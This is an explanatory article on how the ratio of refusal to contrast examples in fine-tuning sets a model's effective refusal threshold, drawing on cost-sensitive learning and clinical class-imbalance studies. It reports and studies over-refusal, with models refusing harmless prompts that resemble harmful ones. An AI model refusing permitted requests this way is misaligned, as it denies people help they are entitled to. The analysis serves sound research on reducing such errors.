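# The Ratio of Positive to Contrast Examples in Behavioral Fine-Tuning, and What It Encodes

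## What are contrast examples, and which ratio does a developer choose?

Behavioral fine-tuning is extra training that gives an existing AI model a particular behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, flagging abusive messages or admitting it does not know an answer. Developers show the model cases where it should behave that way and, usually, similar cases where it should not. They choose how many of each to include, and the ratio helps determine how readily the finished model shows the behavior.

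A small dataset for teaching a chatbot to refuse might contain three kinds of requests. Some call for a refusal, such as "How do I shoot someone?" Others are harmless but share wording with the dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?", and are paired with a helpful answer. The rest are ordinary requests to draft an email or fix a line of code. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the two shooting questions to illustrate false refusal, in which a model rejects a safe request because it resembles a dangerous one.

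The question about shooting someone, together with its refusal, is a *positive example*, meaning one where the model should show the trained behavior. The photography question is a *contrast example*, which resembles a positive example but should not produce the behavior. "Positive" means that the behavior should be present, as in a positive medical test, not that it is good. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls contrast examples "borderline prompts", and Kim and Kim call them pseudo-harmful.

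Contrast examples can resemble positive ones in keywords, topic or framing. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training set with 50,050 plainly worded harmless prompts that share keywords or sensitive topics with harmful ones, such as a question about legitimate sites for copyright-free ebooks. Another 78,706 harmless prompts have the elaborate framing of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's restrictions.

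### From example answers to error rates

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a target response for each prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the target more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

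Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is its target response, and π is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the next token. *D* is the whole dataset, including both refusals and ordinary answers. The proportions affect training through the average over *D*. If refusals make up a fifth of the examples, they have a fifth of the weight in that average, and adding ordinary chat data lowers their weight without changing the refusals themselves. The number of examples is only a rough guide to their influence, though, because the inner sum runs over tokens, and a long answer contributes more terms than a two-line refusal.

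A chatbot trained this way writes a refusal or an answer. A classifier produces a score instead, which makes the decision easier to inspect. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier that receives a piece of content and a yes/no question about it, such as whether it promotes violence. The classifier's outputs for "yes" and "no" yield a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the content if the number exceeds a *decision threshold* of 0.5. Chat models can have a threshold too. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin each response with a marker for refusing or for answering, and used the refusal marker's probability as a score.

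Suppose such a system scores the question about shooting someone at 0.9 and the photography question at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it refuses both. Refusing the photographer is a *false positive*, which means acting when it should not. A threshold of 0.7 removes that error, but the system then answers a harmful request in veiled language that scores 0.65. That is a *false negative*, a failure to act when it should. Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, called an *operating point*. Moving a model's threshold traces out its *trade-off curve*, which engineers call the ROC curve and which runs from refusing everything to refusing nothing. A model that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart has a better curve, so it can make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

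In one experiment, Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on conventional refusals and ordinary instructions, which produced a model that refused readily. It complied with only 2% of the harmful prompts in each of two test sets. It also answered only 39% and 41% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in two other sets, where evasive half-answers counted as refusals.

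*Calibration* is a separate property of the scores. If a model is calibrated, about 90% of the requests it scores at 0.9 are harmful. A badly calibrated model can still rank requests in the right order, in which case a developer can find a usable threshold by trial. Jain and colleagues noted that the refusal probability might not be perfectly calibrated, so they tried a range of thresholds and measured the refusals each produced.

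How many users meet each kind of error depends on the model's error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of positive cases among those the model meets in use. Imagine 10,000 requests of which 1% are harmful, and a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. It refuses 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes. If half the requests were harmful, only about one in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. The developer picks the proportions of the training data, which need not match either setting.

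### Three things "the ratio" can mean

A *training ratio* is the number of positive examples divided by the number of negative ones, and it is hard to interpret unless the developer says which examples count as negative. When the positives are refusals, the negatives may be contrast examples only, or every example that has an ordinary answer. People also use "ratio" for a different quantity, the share of behavior data (refusals and contrast examples together) in the whole training mix.

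The main training run in *WildTeaming at Scale* shows how much these measures can differ. It used 100,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 100,000 harmless lookalikes, all from WildJailbreak, plus 300,000 general examples with refusals removed. The ratio of refusals to lookalikes is 1:1, but the ratio of refusals to all negatives is 1:4. Refusals and lookalikes together make up 40% of the mix.

Kim and Kim's training set has the same four-to-one proportion, with 1,024 randomly chosen general instructions and 256 harmful requests. They used lookalikes only in their tests, not in training. Refusals make up a fifth of the examples in both mixes, but reporting only that figure would hide that the first mix has as many contrast examples as refusals, while Kim and Kim's has none by design.

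In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) taught a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse, using 1,539 refusals and a contrast set of 145 examples of help with benign requests. Between two versions they changed only the number of general examples, from 200 to 1,700, so the ratio of refusals to contrast examples stayed the same while the ratio of each to general examples changed.

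| Training mix | Refusals | Contrast examples | General examples | Refusals to contrast | Refusals to all negatives | Behavior data in mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1:1 | 1:4 | 40% |
| Kim and Kim | 256 | 0 | 1,024 | none | 1:4 | 20% |
| Menezes and colleagues, version 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6:1 | 4.5:1 | 89% |
| Menezes and colleagues, version 3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 10.6:1 | 1:1.2 | about 50% |

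Large general-purpose training runs dilute the behavior data much more. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources for an open chat model, and its three safety datasets supply 110,295 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning prompts, or 5%. One of the three, WildJailbreak, has nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts (132,778 and 128,756). Olmo's developers used only part of it. That part may have kept the even split between refusals and lookalikes, but it made up only 2.3% of their mix.

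Developers set more than one of these quantities. The Llama 3 developers describe balancing adversarial prompts against borderline ones, with a higher proportion of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas. They separately varied the proportion of safety data to helpfulness data, and found that their 8-billion-parameter model needed relatively more safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety. They do not give the final proportions in their account of the search.

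### Pairing does not fix the proportion

Many contrast examples come in pairs. A *contrast pair* is a positive example and a contrast example that differ in little besides the feature that should decide the response. *SafetyPairs* (2025) applies this idea to images. It uses an editing model to flip a picture's safety label by changing one detail, such as an insulting gesture, and leaving the rest alone. Because the two pictures have the same background and style, a learner cannot use either to tell them apart.

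Pairing examples with similar counterparts and using equal numbers of each kind are separate choices, and a developer can make either one without the other. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), the training data alternates harmful prompts one for one with harmless prompts in jailbreak style, which makes the counts equal but doesn't require any harmless prompt to be the twin of a particular harmful one. XSTest, a widely used test of false refusal, has closely related prompts in unequal numbers. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes it as 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar vocabulary.

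Matched pairs start at a ratio of one to one, since each pair contributes one example of each kind, but the final ratio depends on the pipeline. Shieldstral's developers made some of their data by keeping a harmful text fixed and changing the question about it. A text that promotes violence gets "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about some other harm. Because there are many harms that a given text does not contain, this method produces more negative examples than positive ones. To compensate, the developers copied each positive example several times, rewording the instruction and question each time.

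Another part of the same dataset tended toward more positive examples instead. A language model rewrote a safe text into a harmful one and supplied two questions, one about a category that the new text matched and one about a neighboring category that it did not. This produced one positive and one contrast example. But the categories form a hierarchy, and a text that violates a narrow category also violates the broader ones above it, so the developers added another positive example for each broader category. Both parts of the dataset rely on contrast, and neither has a natural ratio that the developers could simply have accepted.

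Copying examples is a form of *resampling*, which changes how often a class appears in training. *Reweighting* instead changes how much each example counts in the loss. A developer with 1,000 contrast pairs can keep them all and get an effective ratio of three to one by drawing every refusal three times or by multiplying the loss on every refusal by three. Sampling can also change the behavior data's share of the mix. Olmo's developers reused the same three safety datasets at a later stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Those datasets supplied about 10% of the prompts there, twice their share in the earlier stage.

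The ratio also needs care when a developer uses a ready-made dataset. Jain and colleagues got about 10,000 refusals but only about 1,000 contrast examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline for various reasons. They considered that too few contrast examples. For a more controlled experiment, they generated 2,000 questions about news from after the model's training data ended, which it should decline, and 2,000 about earlier news, which it should answer.

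### Why developers search for a proportion

The proportion of refusals in the training data affects how often a model refuses, so developers have trained several models with different proportions until one refused at the rate they wanted. Jain and colleagues call this the current default and object that each new preference about refusals may require training another model.

Menezes and colleagues ran such a search. Their version 2, with 200 general examples, refused all 16 harmful test prompts and 17 of 34 harmless ones. Version 3, with 1,700 general examples, refused 14 of the harmful prompts and 8 of the harmless ones. For version 4, they raised the number of helpful examples to 280, with extra copies of conversations about personal crises, because version 3 still refused some people who wanted to help a friend. They chose version 4, which refused 15 of the harmful prompts and 4 of the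 harmless ones. With test sets this small, a difference of one or two harmful prompts could easily be chance, but the fall from 17 false refusals to 4 is less likely to be.

The same proportion of contrast examples can produce different refusal rates in different models, so a ratio that suits one may not suit another. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports on two Arabic-language models, each trained on 95% benign examples and 5% refusals. ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of benign ones, while Fanar refused 79.0% and 8.6%. The experiments did not fully equalize the amount of training, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

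The wording of refusals can also change how often a model refuses. Kim and Kim kept the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 general ones but deleted the stock apology from each refusal, leaving only the explanation of why the request was harmful. The share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 39% to 71% on one test set and from 41% to 60% on another. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The training ratio is one of several influences on refusal, but every developer has to set it.

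To choose among the resulting models, a developer has to judge how harmful a miss (a false negative) is compared with a false refusal (a false positive). The *cost ratio* is the first harm divided by the second. Version 4 of the Brazilian model made 13 fewer false refusals than version 2 on 34 harmless requests, and one more miss on 16 harmful ones. If those rates are accurate and half of all requests are harmful, version 4 is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 6 times as harmful as a false refusal. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the limit is about 600 times. The *implied cost ratio* of a training mix is the cost ratio that would make that mix the right choice. Under some assumptions, a short formula gives it from the training ratio and the base rate.

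## How does the ratio of training examples set a decision threshold?

The best decision threshold depends on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. The ratio of positive to contrast examples in the training data helps determine the threshold a model in effect applies. Setting these two thresholds equal shows how severe the training ratio implies one error is relative to the other.

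### The threshold that costs least

Take a request that is harmful with probability *p*. Refusing it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, written *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Answering it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of answering is *p* times the cost of a false negative, *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Refusing is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> is less than *pC*<sub>FN</sub>, and solving for *p* gives

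$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

where *c* is the cost ratio, *C*<sub>FN</sub>/*C*<sub>FP</sub>. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 0.1, and the model should refuse a request that has an 85% chance of being harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that sensibly blocks a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

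Doctors use the same rule in reverse, to infer from a threshold how much worse they consider one kind of error than the other. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, point out that treating everyone whose risk exceeds 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

"Cost" here means how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one on the same case. A cost table supplied with a German loan dataset assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer, and 0 to correct decisions. Elkan argues that the 1 should instead appear as a profit from lending to good customers, because denying a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is. This correction changes the bank's total but not its decisions, because in both versions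 the wrong decision is worse than the right one by 5 for a defaulter and by 1 for a good customer. Either way, the bank should deny a loan when the chance of default exceeds one in six. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

### Elkan's theorem

Most learning programs have no setting for how serious each type of error is. *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101* (Provost, 2000) traced their usual threshold of 0.5 to the assumptions that the goal is to minimize errors and that the cases in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. If a chat model can start its reply by either refusing or answering, and always picks the more probable option, its threshold is also 0.5.

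A developer who wants a threshold of 0.1 can move the cutoff. The alternative is to leave the cutoff at 0.5 and change the training data until it has the same effect. Elkan proved how large the change must be. Suppose the training data has the same proportions as the cases in use, the learner acts above a probability *p*₀, and the developer wants it to act above *p*\* instead. The developer should multiply the number of negative examples by

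$$k = \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

The proof is easiest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful})}{P(x\mid \text{harmless})}$$

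The left side is the odds that a particular request *x* is harmful. The first factor on the right is the overall odds that a request is harmful. The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is how much more often a request like *x* turns up among harmful requests than among harmless ones.

Multiplying the number of harmless examples by *k*, choosing at random which ones to drop or copy, divides the overall odds by *k*. The likelihood ratio stays the same, because a random selection of harmless requests looks like the whole set. A learner that fits the new data therefore gives every request its old odds divided by *k*. It acts when those new odds exceed *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀), which happens when the old odds exceed *k* times *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀). The developer wants it to act when the old odds exceed *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*). Setting these two thresholds on the old odds equal and solving for *k* gives the theorem.

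With the usual *p*₀ of 0.5, the second fraction is 1 and *k* is *C*<sub>FP</sub>/*C*<sub>FN</sub>. Suppose a developer has a random sample of real traffic with 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and judges a miss to be nine times as bad as a false refusal. Under the theorem, the developer should keep a ninth of the harmless requests, which leaves 100 of each kind.

Throwing away 800 examples is wasteful, and Elkan notes that weights do the same job. Volk and Singer (2021), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems*, write out the weighted version for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. With a threshold of 0.5 it is

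$$L = -\,y\log \hat y \;-\; \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\,(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)$$

where *y* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and *ŷ* is the model's probability that the request is harmful. In the example, each harmless request would count a ninth as much as each harmful one. Reweighting and resampling are interchangeable in this theory, though not always in practice.

### The implied cost ratio

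Elkan's theorem starts from a known cost ratio and a sample with realistic proportions. Developers of refusal data usually have neither, but the same algebra gives the cost ratio implied by whatever mix they choose.

Let *r* be the training odds, meaning positive examples divided by all negative ones, and let *d* be the deployment odds, meaning harmful requests divided by harmless ones in use. A model that fits its training data and acts above 0.5 refuses a request when *r* times the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. The least-cost rule calls for a refusal when *d* times the likelihood ratio exceeds 1/*c*. The two rules coincide when

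$$c = \frac{r}{d} = \frac{\text{training odds}}{\text{deployment odds}}$$

If the model acts above some other threshold *t*, the implied cost ratio is *r*/*d* multiplied by (1 − *t*)/*t*.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, so the deployment odds are 1 to 999. Balanced training data has odds of 1 to 1, which is 999 times the deployment odds, so the model refuses in the way that would be best if one miss were as bad as 999 false refusals. Training data with 5% harmful examples has odds of 1 to 19, which makes one miss as bad as about 53 false refusals. The table gives this number for several combinations of training and deployment odds.

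| Harmful share of training data | 1 in 1,000 harmful in use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 999 | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 20% | 250 | 25 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 53 | 5.2 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The same dataset can therefore imply opposite judgments about which error is worse, depending on where the model is used. With 5% harmful examples, a miss counts as far worse than a false refusal if the model serves the general public and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. If the same model works behind a filter that passes on only suspicious requests, 1 in 10 of them harmful, the implied cost ratio falls to 0.47, and a false refusal counts as about twice as bad as a miss. A developer who doesn't know whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful has about a tenfold uncertainty in the implied cost ratio too.

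Balanced training data sets the threshold at the base rate, so the model in effect acts on every case whose risk is above average. If the average risk is 0.1%, it refuses a request with a 0.2% chance of being harmful. This threshold implies that answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing 999 harmless ones, which is the number of harmless requests for each harmful one.

Some ways of scoring models also set how much each kind of error counts. A common score for problems with a rare class is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which gives the two classes equal weight however rare one of them is. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* shows that, given enough data, suitable probability estimates and a threshold found by trial are enough to do well on this score. A developer who picks the model with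 the best average is weighting the two kinds of error as balanced training would, even if the training data was not balanced.

### Why a ratio does not reveal its author's reasons

The cost ratio and the base rate affect the best operating point only through their product. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show this on the trade-off curve, with the false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical one. If *b* is the base rate, the expected cost per case is

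$$b\,(1-\text{TPR})\,C_{FN} + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}\,C_{FP}$$

Points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is (1 − *b*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> divided by *bC*<sub>FN</sub>, and the best operating point is where the highest such line touches the curve. In their example, negatives outnumber positives five to one. If the errors are equally costly, the slope is 5, so a change that raises the false positive rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it raises the true positive rate by at least five. If a false negative is 25 times as costly as a false positive, the slope drops to 1/5, the same as if the errors were equally costly and positives outnumbered negatives five to one. Ling and Sheng (2008) state in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that doubling the positive cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of a false negative or halving the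 cost of a false positive.

As a result, nobody can work out from a dataset's proportions how common its author expected harmful requests to be, or how bad they considered each kind of error. Suppose one developer expects half of all requests to be harmful and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, while another expects 1 in 1,000 to be harmful and considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Both should train on balanced data, and if they use the same examples and training method, they get the same model.

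The author may also have chosen the ratio without considering base rates or the relative seriousness of errors. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which were at war. Because each war carries more statistical information than each case of peace, they recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the rest, seldom more than two to five times as many. A ratio of 1 to 3 in such a study reflects the expense of collecting data, and they correct the estimates for the artificial proportions. A developer who uses the same sampling plan without the correction gets a model that weighs false positives against false negatives in a ratio nobody chose.

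Something similar can happen when a developer only means to treat two classes equally. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model whose developers gave each person who died 124 times the weight of each survivor (124/125 versus 1/125), so that both outcomes would have equal importance. A clinic that acted on the model's output at a threshold of 0.5, for patients like those in the data, would be treating one missed death as equal to 124 false alarms. Many people might accept that figure, but it presumably came from the rarity of suicide in the data rather than from a comparison of harms.

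The practice is common enough to have become a fallback rule. Ling and Sheng mention that developers who don't know the error costs can set them from the class ratio, so that a miss counts for more when the positive class is rarer. Volk and Singer object that rarity is not a measure of harm, since missing a severe illness can be far worse, relative to a false alarm, than the ratio of healthy to ill patients would suggest.

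### Correcting the probabilities

Changing the proportions also distorts the model's probabilities. After balanced training, a score of 0.9 means that 90% of requests with that score would be harmful if half of all requests were harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 requests is actually harmful, the odds of 9 to 1 must be divided by 999, which gives a probability of about 0.9%. A request would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

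Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes: multiply each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its share of the training data, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With two classes and logarithms of the odds, it is a subtraction:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}} - \log\frac{r}{d}$$

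Here *p*<sub>train</sub> is the model's output and *p*<sub>use</sub> is the corrected probability. The amount subtracted is the logarithm of the implied cost ratio at a threshold of 0.5. It is the same for every request, so the correction never changes which of two requests ranks as riskier. The trade-off curve therefore stays the same, and only the threshold that corresponds to each point on it changes.

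King and Zeng give the equivalent correction for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds. They subtract the same logarithm from the intercept, the constant in the sum, and leave the other coefficients unchanged. They also describe an alternative used during training, which weights each class by its true share divided by its share of the sample. Weighting works better when the model leaves out something important about the data, but it uses the data slightly less efficiently when the model is correct.

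Both corrections require the base rate. When it is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabeled cases. They start with the training proportions as their estimate, use it to correct each case's probability, and average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, repeating until the estimate stops changing. To test this, they trained small neural networks on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes. On test sets where one class made up only 10% of the cases, the networks were right 90.1% of the time without correction and 94.0% of the time with a correction based on the true proportion. The method overestimated the proportion at 14.7%, but correcting with that estimate still raised accuracy to 93.6%.

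### Evidence from clinical risk models

Medicine offers a good test of the theory because many diseases are rare and researchers often balance their data before training. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues took records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumor in or near an ovary, about 20% of them malignant. They fitted logistic regressions to predict malignancy from the woman's age, the tumor's diameter and the number of small growths inside it. They trained some models on the original data and others on data they had balanced by discarding benign cases at random, copying malignant ones, or using SMOTE, which creates artificial cases between existing ones.

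Balancing the data changed how many tumors the models called malignant, but not how well they told malignant from benign. The area under the trade-off curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.79 or 0.80 throughout. At a threshold of 0.5, models trained on unbalanced data caught about 30% of the malignant tumors and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, had almost the same effect as balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 0.5, as the theory predicts. With either change, the models caught 69% to 75% of the malignant tumors and cleared 74% to 78% of the benign ones. Either choice implies that missing a cancer is about 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

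Balancing also distorted the probabilities by about the predicted amount. The researchers measured this with the *calibration intercept*, the constant one must add to a model's log-odds to make them right on average. A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0, and a negative intercept means that the model overstates the risk. With 19.2% malignant cases, balancing should produce an intercept of about −1.44. The observed intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for the models trained on unbalanced data.

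Simulations gave similar results over a wider range. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues generated 2,000 training sets for each of 24 scenarios, in which 1%, 10% or 30% of cases were positive. For these rates, the formula predicts intercepts of −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85 after balancing, and the median intercepts were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data brought the medians back to nearly 0, except in one scenario where discarding negatives had left about 25 positives and 25 negatives to fit 24 predictors.

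Balancing the training data is especially harmful if a clinic later applies a threshold chosen by weighing missed cancers against unnecessary referrals. Suppose doctors in the ovarian study decide to refer patients above a risk of 30%, which treats a missed cancer as 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. In a model with balanced training, a score of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 9%. The clinic would therefore refer patients as though a missed cancer were almost ten times as bad, because the balanced data and the threshold would both add weight to missed cancers. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that at thresholds of 30% and above, using the models with balanced data was worse by the doctors' own standard than referring nobody.

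These results are also relevant to older claims that balancing improves a classifier. Provost complained in 2000 that many studies claimed to solve the problem of a rare class by resampling, without asking whether a better threshold would have worked as well. In the ovarian study, changing the threshold would have worked as well as resampling.

### Assumptions behind the formula

Elkan's proof requires that each class look the same in training and in use. The developer may change the number of harmless examples, but not the mix of kinds. King and Zeng illustrate the danger of changing the mix with a study that compares liver cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. Besides having cancer, the patients had sought care, found a specialist and taken the right tests. A model could learn to detect those differences instead of cancer, and adjusting the intercept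 would not fix this. King and Zeng suggest drawing the healthy group from people who took the same test and did not have the disease.

Refusal data usually violates this assumption by design. Contrast examples are not a random sample of harmless requests, so adding them changes the likelihood ratio as well as the overall odds, but the formula accounts only for the odds. The implied cost ratio is most meaningful when the negatives are ordinary traffic, and is a rough guide at best when they also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

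The formula also assumes one cost ratio for all cases, but costs can vary widely. In Elkan's card-payment example, blocking a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and blocking a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a payment earns 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is not. The bank should then block a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%, so no single training ratio fits both. Harmful requests vary at least as much, from insults to help with weapons, so a single ratio for all of them can only reflect some kind of average. Ling and Sheng describe one remedy, which is to choose training examples with a probability proportional to the cost of getting each one wrong.

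Many chat models choose their words partly at random. If a model gives refusal a probability of 0.6 for some request and samples its reply accordingly, it will refuse in about six of ten attempts. Such a model has no sharp threshold, so changing the training ratio alters how often it refuses rather than which requests it refuses.

Finally, the learner has to turn the proportions of its data into probabilities as Bayes' rule prescribes. Elkan doubted that common learners would do so usefully. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every feature as independent evidence, tends to produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Cutting the negatives tenfold multiplies the odds it assigns by ten, but this raises a score of 0.0001 only to about 0.001, so few decisions change. For this kind of learner, Elkan recommends finding a threshold by trial instead.

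Decision trees sort cases through a series of questions. Elkan proved that under one standard criterion for choosing those questions, the class proportions have no effect on the choice, and he argued that under other criteria the effect is usually small. But the proportions matter a great deal when the program later prunes the tree. If the training data contains very few positives, pruning may remove every question and leave a tree that labels every case negative. For both kinds of learner, he advised training on the data as it is and applying the least-cost threshold to the resulting probabilities.

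Newer learning algorithms give mixed results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical problems with data from 605,842 patients, balancing the classes one to one. The table compares the calibration intercept the formula predicts with the intercepts they measured. Before balancing, all six models had intercepts between −0.20 and 0.20. XGBoost and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, and AutoGluon automatically combines several kinds of model.

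| Problem and learner | Positive cases | Predicted intercept | After copying positives | After discarding negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.61 | −0.63 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.32 | −1.38 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
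| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | −1.36 | −3.51 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

Logistic regression follows the formula closely whichever way the researchers balanced the data. For the models in the last two rows, discarding negatives shifted the odds by about the predicted amount, but copying positives shifted them much less. In the model of deaths in intensive care, the formula predicts that balancing will inflate the odds about 21-fold, but copying inflated them only about 2.5-fold. Discarding and copying therefore led to very different thresholds, even though both produced a one-to-one ratio. A likely reason is overfitting, since a flexible learner can memorize the copied patients individually, which raises its estimates for them more than for new patients.

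*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations with several learners, including random forests, XGBoost and support vector machines. Balancing again led models to overstate risk, and re-estimating the intercept did not always correct this. In those cases, balancing had done more than shift all the log-odds by a constant, so the implied cost ratio no longer fully described the model. Large neural networks can also memorize their training data, so the formula still needs to be tested on them.

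## Does the relation hold in neural networks and safety classifiers?

Changing the proportions of the training data shifts a neural network's threshold, though not always by the amount that Elkan's theorem predicts. Reweighting examples is less reliable than discarding them. A network that trains until it fits every example can end up with nearly the same threshold whatever weights its developer chose. Fine-tuning of language models usually stops well before that point, so the weights still affect the threshold, but how much depends on how long training lasts.

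### Why a network can ignore class weights

Class weights matter most when no setting of a model's parameters classifies every training example correctly. Giving harmful requests more weight then makes the model misclassify some harmless ones to get more of the harmful ones right. A large network can often classify all its training examples correctly under any weights. Researchers call such data *separable*, and the weights can then influence only where the network puts the boundary in the gap between the two classes.

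An example with one feature, *x*, shows what happens in the gap. Suppose the nearest harmful request is at *x* = 1 and the nearest harmless one at *x* = −1. The model's log-odds that a request is harmful are *ax* + *b*, and it refuses when they are above zero. The developer multiplies the loss on harmful requests by *w*. Once the model classifies both requests correctly with some confidence, its loss on them is approximately

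$$w\,e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)}$$

For any given *a*, the best *b* is half the logarithm of *w*, which puts the boundary at

$$x = -\frac{\log w}{2a}$$

With equal weights the boundary is at 0, in the middle of the gap. With a weight of 256 and *a* = 5, it is at −0.55, so the model refuses many requests that lie closer to the harmless example than to the harmful one. But training continues past *a* = 5, because a larger *a* always reduces the loss further. At *a* = 20 the boundary is at −0.14, and it keeps moving toward the middle as *a* grows.

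Discarding examples works differently, because it can remove the ones nearest the gap. If the developer discards the harmless request at −1 and the next nearest is at −3, the middle of the gap moves from 0 to −1, and the model refuses more. Elkan's theorem predicts the direction of this shift, but its size depends on which examples remain. Copying examples leaves the gap unchanged, so in the long run it has no more effect than weighting them. That may help explain why copying positives shifted some of the clinical models much less than discarding negatives did.

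Two common practices preserve some of a weight's effect. Early stopping ends training while *a* is still small, and L2 regularization penalizes the squared size of the parameters, which keeps *a* from growing without limit. The threshold then depends on the stopping time or the penalty strength, neither of which reflects how serious each kind of error is. In the example, the same weight of 256 puts the boundary at −0.55 or −0.14, depending on when the developer stops training.

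Another approach changes the loss so that the shift grows along with *a*. *Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate confidence margin for each class, set by dividing the model's score by a different number for positive and negative examples. In the one-feature example, the two margins would divide the gap in a fixed proportion that longer training would not undo. The method is meant to reduce total errors on imbalanced data, but it could also be used to favor one kind of error over the other.

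### What happens in long training runs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether a result proved for linear classifiers also holds for ordinary nonlinear networks. The proof shows that on separable data, gradient descent (the usual step-by-step method of reducing the loss) moves a linear classifier toward the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class, regardless of how the examples are weighted.

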